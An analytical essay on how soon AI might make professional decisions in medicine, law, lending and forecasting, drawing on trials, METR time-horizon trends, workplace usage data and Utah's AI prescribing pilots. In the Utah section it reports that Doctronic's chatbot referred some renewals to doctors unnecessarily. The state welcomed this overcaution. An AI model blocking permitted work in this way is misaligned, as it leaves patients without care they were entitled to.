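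A doctor who reviews an AI's answers can make them less accurate overall. Suppose an AI is right in 90 cases out of 100, and the doctor corrects six of its ten mistakes. The review improves on the AI only if the doctor wrongly overrules fewer than six of the 90 correct answers, or about 7%. If a better AI is right in 98 cases and the doctor still corrects 60% of its mistakes, the doctor fixes only 1.2 cases in 100, and must wrongly overrule less than about 1.2% of the correct answers for the review to help. As the AI improves, the doctor has to be more selective about when to overrule it.

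The Kenyan trial suggests clinicians aren't nearly that selective. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered the AI's advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. The officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the officers' choice to follow it or not was unjustified 72% of the time. Goh's 2024 result fits the same explanation, because doctors with GPT-4 scored 16 points lower than GPT-4 alone, although that trial didn't measure why.

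Other results are less favourable to Emanuel. GPT-4 alone was no better than assisted doctors at treatment decisions, and AMIE's plans were less practical than those of clinicians who had read its notes. In Kenya, the experts judged 42 of the 1,000 pieces of advice at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, including 11 that were plainly both, and an autonomous system would have acted on all 42.

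The prediction is modest because it requires AI to win at only "some" tasks. For diagnosing difficult cases from a written description, it had arguably come true by 2024, six years early. There is much less evidence for the care of real patients. None of the trials described here randomly assigned patients to AI alone or to a doctor with AI, the comparison that would settle the question.

The essay also forecasts that some clinical workflows will use autonomous AI by 2030. According to epocrates, however, payment systems have no category for care without a clinician, and liability rules assume that a person is supervising.

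### Why a more accurate decision-maker can be worse

These accuracy figures count every mistake equally. MedBound Times' *ChatGPT Health Missed Over Half of Medical Emergencies in AI Triage Test* reports a *Nature Medicine* study that measured the most dangerous kind of mistake separately. ChatGPT Health recognised clear emergencies such as strokes, but it advised less urgent care in 52% of the cases that doctors considered emergencies. Some of those patients had early respiratory failure. If emergencies made up 2% of all cases and the system judged every other case correctly, it would still be about 99% accurate overall.

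Lending shows how much this can matter. As in the bakery example, suppose a bank makes $20,000 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $100,000 on one that fails. Of its 100 applicants, 80 would repay and 20 would default. A cautious loan officer rejects 16 good applicants and approves two bad ones. A model rejects two good applicants and approves ten bad ones.

| | Correct decisions | Good loans made | Bad loans made | Profit |
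|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officer | 82% | 64 | 2 | $1,080,000 |
| Model | 88% | 78 | 10 | $560,000 |

The model is right more often but earns the bank about half as much. If the model gives reliable probabilities, a developer can correct this by having it approve a loan only when the chance of failure is below one in six. Doing the same in medicine requires someone to decide how many unnecessary hospital trips are acceptable to avoid missing one heart attack, and doctors and patients may disagree.

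Rare mistakes are also hard to find in a test. If a system makes a dangerous error in 3% of its consultations, there is about a 5% chance that 100 consultations will pass without one (0.97^100). None of AMIE's 100 chats was stopped for safety, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out a dangerous error rate of nearly 3%. At a clinic with 10,000 visits a year, that rate would mean dangerous errors in up to 300 visits.

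### Models and judges on the same case

Experts disagree more fundamentally in law, where they may not agree on what makes a decision good. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The case had four versions, which varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision fit precedent. A judge who applies the law strictly should respond to the precedent and ignore the defendant's character.

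In Posner and Saran's experiment, GPT-4o followed the precedent and was not swayed by the sympathetic portrayal. The portrayal did influence the human judges, while the precedent had little effect on them. Law students in the same experiment behaved like the model. Posner and Saran tried to prompt GPT-4o to decide more like the judges, but couldn't.

This could mean that the model judges better. Two defendants who did the same thing should get the same ruling, and a lawyer advising a client needs to know that courts will follow precedent. It could also mean that the judges know something the students have yet to learn. Legislators and earlier courts can't foresee every case, so an experienced judge may bend a rule when applying it strictly would be unjust. Posner and Saran (2025) take the second view in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*. They want AI to support judges rather than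 replace them, because they think human judging involves something that AI by its nature can't reproduce.

The experiment shows that the judges responded to sympathy, but not whether they did so out of wisdom or bias, so it can't establish which side is right. The 31 judges were also spread over four versions, leaving only about eight per version. Unlike in a real appeal, they had no real defendant in front of them and no colleagues to argue with.

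*Silicon Formalism* (2026), a follow-up by the same pair, tested a newer model, GPT-5, on a more ordinary dispute over which state's law applied to a car accident. GPT-5 chose the legally correct answer every time, while 61 federal judges did so about 52% of the time. The judges' score is harder to defend as wisdom, because it suggests that two people with the same claim could get different results depending on the judge. Even so, Posner argued in a lecture covered in UChicago Law's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* that AI is unlikely to replace judges soon.

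*Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, 2026) examines experiments in which lawyers and judges asked chatbots what a word in a contract or statute meant. It finds the results brittle and often arbitrary, and argues that nobody has shown that a chatbot's answer measures what the words mean to people. *Justice Not Found* (Paar, 2026) argues that a model can present the facts, state the law and write an opinion that sounds like a judge's without doing a judge's job.

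Developers can measure and reduce brittleness, but Paar's objection would apply even to a perfectly consistent model. How much the objection matters for a forecast depends on the work. A lawyer who advises a client about a likely ruling needs only to predict what judges will do, and a model that always follows precedent might predict badly if judges often depart from it.

### Forecasts, trading and a small shop

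Forecasting tournaments avoid the problem of disagreement because forecasts can be checked against what happened. In ForecastBench, a test from the Forecasting Research Institute, models and people estimate the probability of future events and are scored by the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast for an event that happens scores 0.09, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier tournaments, averaged 0.081, and the best model, GPT-4.5, averaged 0.101. Models' scores were falling by about 0.016 a year, so the gap of 0.020 was equal to a little over a year's progress.

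By summer 2025, AI systems were ahead of most human entrants in open forecasting competitions. A system from the British start-up Mantic finished eighth in that summer's Metaculus Cup. These results are directly relevant to decisions such as lending, which depend on estimating probabilities well. But tournament forecasters start with a precise question and a closing date. A loan officer assessing a bakery, for example, may first have to recognise that its lease is at risk before anyone can estimate the chance of losing it.

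Investing requires acting on a forecast, and the results are very noisy. In Alpha Arena, a public contest in October and November 2025, the research firm Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives. After 17 days, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max was up about 22%, GPT-5 was down about 63%, and four of the six had lost money. If luck alone typically moves a trader's account by 10% a day, it would typically move the account by about 41% over 17 days (10% times the square root of 17), nearly twice the winner's gain. Such contests would have to run much longer or be repeated many times to show which model invests well. Alpha Arena also had no human traders for comparison.

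Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs gave a model a broader job in *Project Vend* (2025). Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, choosing the stock, setting prices, dealing with customers over Slack and paying people to restock the shelves. The shop began with $1,000 and ended with less than $800. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, the model only said it would keep the request in mind. It also sold metal cubes for less than it paid for them, and customers talked it into repeated discounts.

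None of those decisions required difficult analysis. A model asked in writing whether to sell a $15 product for $100 would almost certainly answer correctly. In the shop, the model had to notice the opportunity itself among a month of messages, while customers pressed it for favours. Anthropic later gave the job to Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, with better tools for tracking costs and customers. Weeks with a loss became rare, but the model remained gullible. At one point it was ready to sign a contract to buy onions months ahead at a fixed price, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures.

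## How fast scores rise within a year

A forecast for 2027 depends on how much models improve in twelve months, as well as on what they can do at the time of testing. The best-known measure of this improvement is the time horizon, estimated by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with 50% success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In March 2025, METR reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* that time horizons were doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year (2^(12/3.6)).

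### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays software engineers, machine-learning specialists and security experts to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, it counts as a two-hour task. A model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

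log-odds of success = a − b × log₁₀(task length)

The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is 0 at 50%, about 1.1 at 75% and about 2.2 at 90%. A more capable model has a higher a, and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the length at which the right-hand side equals zero.

A two-hour horizon means that a model succeeds, on average, about half the time on tasks that take people two hours, however long the model itself takes. The success rate can vary widely between tasks of the same length. METR once put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on a third of the tasks of about that length, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each task, so a two-hour task is roughly what a new hire could do in two hours. Someone who knew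 the project might need much less time.

Horizons from different sets of tasks are not directly comparable. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and tested some of the same models again, as METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The old tasks therefore make GPT-5's horizon 16 times as long as GPT-4's, and the new ones make it 59 times as long. The growth rate also depends on the year in which the trend line starts:

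| Tasks | Models released | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original set | 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Original set | Since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| January 2026 set | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Original set | Since 2024 | 109 days | 10-fold |
| January 2026 set | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 report | Not directly comparable | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

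In the November report, the best public models have a horizon of 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was about one hour in March 2025. These figures imply a doubling time of 4.2 months over the 20 months between them, but they were measured on different sets of tasks.

### How reliable the trend is

The growth rate is more reliable than the individual horizons. In a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If every task really takes twice as long as METR estimates, for example, every model's horizon doubles and the growth between models stays the same.

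An error that varied with task length would be more serious. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its fastest people, it would underestimate how long those tasks take, and progress would look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this. As of January, METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest.

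Some tenfold increases in the horizon are also easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so it is much easier for a model to get from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours. GPT-4o had a horizon of about six minutes in 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about an hour in early 2025, so the leading models passed through much of this easier range in between. Trend lines that start in 2024 are therefore probably too steep. The easier range doesn't explain growth since early 2025, because the leading models were already past 30 minutes by then.

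The 2025 part of the trend rests on too few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* criticises METR's original set because only 14 tasks took between one and four hours, the range that the leading models passed through that year. METR's error ranges are therefore wide. It estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes on the January tasks, with a plausible range of 170 to 729. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecaster's surprise when Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Because 12 hours is near the top of the range for Opus 4.5, part of the jump may be noise. However, METR (2026) notes that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the horizons themselves, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

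The pace has changed over time. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January update, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of developers' computing budgets. The tenfold rate in November's report does not show that slowdown yet.

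Progress may be accelerating. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. The 3.6-month doubling time probably already reflects some of this acceleration, so halving it would count some of the acceleration twice.

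### Two series of scores and where they lead

A time horizon has no upper limit, so it can grow tenfold a year for a long time. A percentage score can't. That makes the choice of curve very important for the two best-known tests of finished professional work:

| Test | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | October 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% |
| GDPval | February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 74% |
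| Remote Labor Index | October 2025 | Best at launch | 2.5% |
| Remote Labor Index | July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Remote Labor Index | July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Remote Labor Index | July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

In 2025 Patwardhan and colleagues described the best GDPval scores as rising roughly linearly. Between October and February the win-or-tie rate rose by 26 points, or 6.6 points a month. It can't keep rising at that pace, because it would have passed 100% in June 2026. It would probably level off well below 100%, perhaps near 82%, because the experts often disagree. We therefore can't learn much from GDPval about the next twelve months.

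Scores on the Remote Labor Index have far more room to rise. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark in October 2025, the best automation rate was 2.5%. By July 2026 the best rate was 15.8%, or 6.3 times as high, which is a doubling every 3.4 months. If it kept doubling at that pace, it would reach 100% around April 2027.

A straight line in log-odds goes through the same two points, but the automation rate it predicts levels off as it approaches 100%. The log-odds rose from −3.66 to −1.67, a gain of 1.99. The same gain by April 2027 would bring them to 0.32, an automation rate of 58%. The rate would reach 90% around the end of 2027. Both curves fit the two points perfectly, so we can't tell from them which curve is right. METR compared curves for its time horizons using many more AI models, and found that an exponential fitted the period from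 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line.

Both projections also depend on a small number of successes at the start. The starting rate of 2.5% is 6 projects out of 240. The doubling time would be 2.8 months if the best model had happened to succeed on four projects, and 4.3 months if it had succeeded on nine.

The test conditions had also changed by July, when the agents had more time, more software and an AI critic. Some of the rise may come from these changes, and developers can't repeat the gain from introducing a critic. The extra time and software probably contributed little on their own, because Claude Opus 4.5 scored low with them.

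The spending limit is harder to dismiss, because Fable 5's was three times as high as the other models' and nobody has published a score for it at the lower limit. Without Fable 5, the best July score is 8.3%, which gives a doubling time of 5.2 months. Exponential growth would then reach 100% in early 2028 instead of April 2027. The log-odds line would give 24% in April 2027 instead of 58%, so more than half of that projection depends on one model with a larger budget. Testing a 2025 model with the July software and Fable 5's budget would show how much of the rise came from better models.

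### Sudden jumps or broad improvement

An average score can rise because models suddenly master a few kinds of work or because they get slightly better at nearly everything. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT FutureTech tested which is happening. They took 6,648 tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. They kept only tasks that involve text and for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%.

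GPT-5 turned each task into a short, realistic case with all the information needed. Forty-one models released between June 2023 and August 2025 then answered in up to 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9 by how a manager would see them. They weren't told that AI had written the answers. A 7 meant the answer was just good enough to use without edits, an 8 meant it matched an average worker's, and a 9 meant it was better. Across 60,845 ratings, 60% of answers scored at least 7, about 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9.

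Mertens and colleagues found that models' success rates fell gradually as tasks got longer. When a task took people ten times as long, the log-odds of success fell by 0.27, compared with 1.08 when they analysed METR's data in the same way. A model that succeeds on 60% of tasks of one length would therefore succeed on about 53% of tasks ten times as long in the MIT data, but on only about 34% in METR's. The decline would be much steeper if progress came in "crashing waves", with models doing very well on short tasks and very badly on long ones until an improvement suddenly brought longer tasks within reach.

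They considered several explanations for why the MIT slope is flatter than METR's. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks hardly changed its slope. Errors in workers' estimates of task length could flatten the MIT slope, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap. They think the difference more likely comes from the kind of work, because an attempt to find a subtle bug either succeeds or fails, while there are many acceptable ways to write a staff memo.

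The leading models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% in spring 2024 to just over 70% in summer 2025. At most task lengths, the gain was 8 to 10 percentage points a year. But in the same data, the time horizon (the task length at which models reach a given success rate) doubles every 2.7 months, or grows about 22-fold a year. Both figures are correct because the success rate falls only slightly as tasks get longer, so a small gain at every length greatly extends the time horizon. For this reason, Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the success rate.

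The same conversion applies to METR's tenfold growth. With a slope of 1.08, a tenfold longer horizon adds 1.08 to the log-odds, so a task on which models succeed half the time this year would have a success rate of about 75% next year. That is a much bigger improvement than the MIT study found, even though tenfold is less than 22-fold. But it is less dramatic than "tenfold" might sound, since models would still fail a quarter of the time.

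If the MIT trend continued, models would produce usable answers to most of the tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. They would produce work as good as an average worker's 85% to 96% of the time, and near-perfect success at that standard might take until 2035. Mertens and colleagues consider these projections the fast end of what is likely, because computing budgets can't keep growing at their recent rate.

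That may be too cautious. The newest model in the study dates from August 2025, and GDPval scores rose much faster in the months that followed. Their log-odds increased by about 1.1 in four months, roughly three times what the MIT trend would add in a year. But the MIT study tests short written answers, so it would largely miss a newer model's ability to build and check a spreadsheet. The 700-word answers also represent only part of jobs that workers said often take many hours, so a 90% success rate in 2030 would not mean that AI could do 90% of the work.

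### Do software trends apply to other professions?

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at fields other than software and found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. METR expects horizons to span several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. In an early version of the comparison, horizons for operating a computer through its screen were about 100 times shorter than those for software, mathematics or science questions.

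If AI improves at the same rate in two fields, a gap like that means one field trails the other by a fixed time. A time horizon 100 times shorter is 6.6 doublings behind, which is a lag of two years if horizons double every 3.6 months and almost four years if they double every seven months. AI could therefore improve as fast in a profession as it does in software and still miss a 2027 deadline for automating that profession's decisions.

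In the MIT study, success rates on written work were 55.6% for computing jobs, 55.6% for business and finance, 64.9% for doctors and other healthcare practitioners, and 49.8% for law, the lowest of any group. Newer models improved by similar amounts in nearly every group. This suggests that models aren't much worse at other professions' work than at computing, despite developers' focus on coding, at least when the prompt already contains all the relevant facts.

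There is less reason for optimism about real workplaces. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared METR-style horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's results were 33 times longer than those OpenAI saw on its own research tasks with the same models, and 41 times longer than Google's. His figures imply horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

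At a constant doubling time of 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap is a delay of about 18 months. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict, which would mean the delay is getting longer. Part of the gap may arise because Naam estimated the METR horizons from a general index of capability instead of testing the models on METR's tasks. Some of the tasks that employees give AI may also be impossible as described, and if more than a fifth were, no model could reach 80% success. Still, these are software and research companies, where METR's results should apply best, so a hospital or law firm has even less reason to expect AI to perform as it does on METR's tests.

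The time horizon may not be the right measure for some professional work, because it relies on tasks that take people longer also being harder for AI. On the Remote Labor Index, models did no worse on long projects than on short ones, so a longer horizon doesn't help predict which projects a model will manage next. The same may be true in lending, where a long spreadsheet could be much easier for a model than a short conversation with an evasive applicant.

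METR's November report also included tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers didn't consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on work that is hard to score too, but a forecaster can't calculate a doubling time for a task like test design, where no model has yet produced a useful result.

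## What workplaces and job statistics show

Benchmark scores measure what a model can do on tasks researchers set. For AI to take over professional decisions by 2027, regulators, courts and employers would also have to allow it. Two American experiments come close to allowing it: Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals and the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator.

### Prescriptions in Utah

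American law allows only licensed professionals to prescribe drugs. In January 2026 Utah waived some of its own rules so that a chatbot made by the company Doctronic could renew prescriptions, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The patient confirms their identity on a website and answers the chatbot's questions about their medicines and medical history, and the chatbot looks up the prescription in a national pharmacy database. If nothing seems wrong, it can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it transfers the patient to a Doctronic doctor.

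The commentary *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that 192 drugs are eligible for AI renewal, for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, only a doctor may start a drug or change a dose, and the list excludes controlled substances. The chatbot therefore decides only whether an existing treatment should continue unchanged. This is still a professional decision, because the patient may have developed a side effect or started another drug that interacts with the first.

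In the first phase of Doctronic's pilot in Utah, a doctor must approve every prescription renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. In the second, the AI sends renewals straight to the pharmacist and the company checks 10% of cases. Originally, Doctronic could move to the second phase after 250 prescriptions in total, little more than one for each drug on the list. Utah now requires 250 within each group of drugs, and the state must still approve the change of phase.

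Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing about 72 and referred the other 28 to a doctor. The reviewing doctors agreed with about 66 of the 72 renewals and wanted more information before approving the other six. They thought 19 of the 28 referrals were appropriate and nine were overcautious. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the state welcomed the overcaution and was in no hurry to reduce it.

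A second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had not approved, and usually agreed with the AI. At least one of the two doctors considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the AI as often as with each other. The 97% figure probably overstates agreement, because Doctronic seems to have sought a second opinion only when the first doctor disagreed with the AI. A second doctor might also have objected to some of the renewals that the first approved.

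The sample was also small, the reviewers worked for Doctronic, and they judged each case on the information the chatbot had gathered, so they might not have known about a symptom it failed to ask about. The figures don't show how patients fared. About three months in, the state had heard of no serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits, according to its status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The state has since started an independent review.

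In August 2026, seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase. Doctors were approving every renewal, so the AI had not yet made any of these decisions alone.

Utah then let AI make a somewhat harder decision. In October 2026 Nolla Health announced that the state had authorised its system to issue first prescriptions for acne, as ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reports. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. For the first 100 patients, two doctors must independently approve each prescription. For up to 500 patients in the next stage, the system prescribes directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards. After that, a doctor checks a 10% sample each month, plus any case with a side effect.

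Nolla's AI, which is being tested in a Utah pilot, can prescribe only pre-approved treatments that patients apply to the skin, and it can't treat severe acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). To advance to the next stage, it needs 95% agreement with doctors, no serious harm to any patient and written approval from the state. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight, so by about January 2027 the AI could be prescribing with only a sample of its prescriptions checked.

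In all of Utah's prescribing pilots, each prescription carries the name and licence of a human doctor. The companies must either have malpractice insurance that covers AI or pay claims themselves, and patients keep all their usual legal remedies. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026) with Doctronic also requires the company to cover any claims against the state's regulators that arise from the pilot.

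How a court would divide the blame is less clear. Normally the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for it, but that rule doesn't fit well when the doctor never saw the case. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't settled whether the company behind the AI is also responsible, mostly because nobody has brought the question to them.

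### An arbitrator that writes drafts

Arbitration needs less help from regulators because the parties can agree on who will settle their dispute. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (November 2025) announced a system for two-party construction disputes that need no hearing. Both parties must opt in, according to Sinnott, a lawyer at Gowling WLG.

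Gorer's *AI Arbitration* (2026) explains that the AI reads the submissions, identifies the issues, summarises the case and drafts an award. According to Troutman's *The AI Arbitrator*, a human arbitrator then decides, and no award is valid without that person's judgement and signature.

The association trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). An outside developer would struggle to get such an archive. But past awards, like recordings of loan officers at work, show how people decided, not whether they decided well.

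In a fact sheet, the American Arbitration Association (2025) put the savings at 20–25% of the time and at least 35% of the cost. Troutman describes these as expected savings.

A more informative number would be how often arbitrators change the draft. An arbitrator who signs every draft unchanged is effectively letting the AI decide, while one who rewrites half of them is using it as a research assistant. The same applies to the doctors who review Doctronic's renewals, but the state publishes how often they disagree.

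### How much work people hand over

Most AI used at work has no formal authority. An employee asks it for something and decides what to do with the result, so the evidence on ordinary use is mainly about tasks.

In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed research tasks that staff gave them and that would take a person two to four hours. In October, the agents completed 46% of these tasks without help, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models.

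The rise from 23% to 46% is a gain of about 1.05 in log-odds in seven months. On METR's tasks, a tenfold increase in time horizon adds about the same amount, and that increase takes a year on METR's latest trend. Much of OpenAI's gain may have come before the summer, since Naam found that the company's internal time horizon grew slowly between June and October. The mix of tasks could also have changed. Researchers may have learned which tasks to hand over, which would exaggerate the agents' progress, or given them harder tasks as they improved, which would hide some of it.

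Few employers today could afford to use AI as heavily as OpenAI does. Its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. No bank would spend that much to help one loan officer, although writing credit memos would take much less AI than AI research does.

Anthropic's Economic Index covers a far wider range of work. Anthropic (2026) analysed a week of Claude use in February and divided it into automation, where the user largely delegates the task, and augmentation, where the user and Claude work on it together. Since November, augmentation had become slightly more common in the Claude app. In the API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software, the share of automation had fallen sharply. Total use was growing, so companies may still have been automating more despite the smaller share.

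Computing accounted for 35% of conversations in the app, and management for only 5%. Customer service stood out in the API, where companies had automated support for billing and payment problems. Automated sales outreach, such as researching potential customers and drafting emails to them, at least doubled its share of API use in three months. So did automated monitoring of financial markets, which included proposing specific investments. Proposing an investment comes close to making a professional decision, though a trader may still choose whether to act on the proposal.

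Anthropic also found that people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 49% of jobs. A loan officer's job with 20 listed tasks would count once people had used Claude for five of them, even if most loan officers had never used it. The figure therefore measures how widely people have tried AI, and is weak evidence of how much of any job it has taken over.

A later Anthropic report on use in spring 2026 rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, a tool built for long independent tasks, than in the chat app and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two-thirds of that difference arose because people delegated more of the work to Claude Code on the same kind of task. For example, a typical blog post took 13 rounds of conversation in chat or Cowork but one prompt in Claude Code. The gap persisted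 when Anthropic compared sessions that ran on the same model.

How much work people delegate to AI depends on the product as well as the model's ability. Lawyers or bankers could start handing over much more of their work once someone builds the right tool for them, even if models stopped improving.

So far, people have stayed closely involved in the most valuable work. In tasks from higher-paid occupations, Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn, but users also took 1.53 times as many turns. Experienced users were less likely than newer ones to give Claude an instruction and leave it to do the rest. Their conversations also succeeded about four percentage points more often, after Anthropic adjusted for the type of task and other differences. That result is less certain because Claude judged which conversations succeeded.

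Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 regular Claude users. Nearly six in ten expected AI to be able to do a larger share of their work in 12 months, and over a third expected it to be able to do most or nearly all of it. The respondents use AI more than most workers, and about 30% had computing jobs, compared with 4% of American workers. Many, especially the more experienced, said AI still lacked judgement and management abilities.

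### What the missing jobs could mean

If AI were replacing professionals on a large scale, employment figures should eventually show it. A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs*, estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to a lack of hiring rather than layoffs, and names AI as a possible cause.

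The fall of 700,000 is the difference between two measured levels of employment, but the 1.5 million also depends on the trend line. Suppose there were 50 million white-collar jobs before the pandemic, and the trend overstates their natural growth by 0.3 percentage points a year. Over seven years, that small error would create an apparent shortfall of about a million jobs, even if no jobs had been lost to AI or any other cause.

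The timing also makes AI an unlikely explanation for the start of the decline. OpenAI released GPT-4 only in March 2023, and a version from the end of that year still had a time horizon of less than ten minutes. American interest rates had risen steeply since early 2022, and many technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. AI could have contributed much more to the decline in 2025 and 2026, but a single total for the whole period can't show whether it did.

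A fall in hiring can have several causes that look the same in job statistics. Suppose a bank's 100 loan officers handle 10,000 applications a year, and the bank doesn't replace ten who leave:

- If AI has taken over a tenth of the work, the remaining 90 officers still handle 10,000 applications, or 111 each.
- If high interest rates have put off borrowers, the 90 officers handle 9,000 applications, or 100 each as before.
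- If the bank has stopped hiring because it expects AI to do the work soon, applications pile up or the officers work longer hours.

In every case the bank lays off no one and has ten fewer jobs. To find out what happened, researchers would need to know how much work the remaining officers did, how many hours it took them, and which of their tasks AI performed.

A small effect on employment doesn't show that AI can do little of an occupation's work. Suppose AI could do tasks that fill 30% of an occupation's hours, 20% of employers use it, and those employers achieve half the possible saving. Total hours would then fall by only 3% (0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5). If the work also became cheaper and customers bought 2% more of it, employment would fall by about 1%. Ordinary changes in the economy could easily hide a fall that small.

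OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) makes a similar observation about the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Passing the test was a famous goal for decades, yet once AI could hold such conversations, "not much about the world changed". Employment data mostly reflects how employers used tools they had already adopted, so it will tend to lag behind what the newest models can do.

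### Whether adoption takes months or decades

People who expect a long delay can point to how the medical profession reacted in Utah. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained to the state that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after it was made, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The board argued that every prescription renewal requires a new review of doses, side effects and drug interactions. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that it vets companies' safety plans thoroughly. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, urged the board to push for continued physician oversight.

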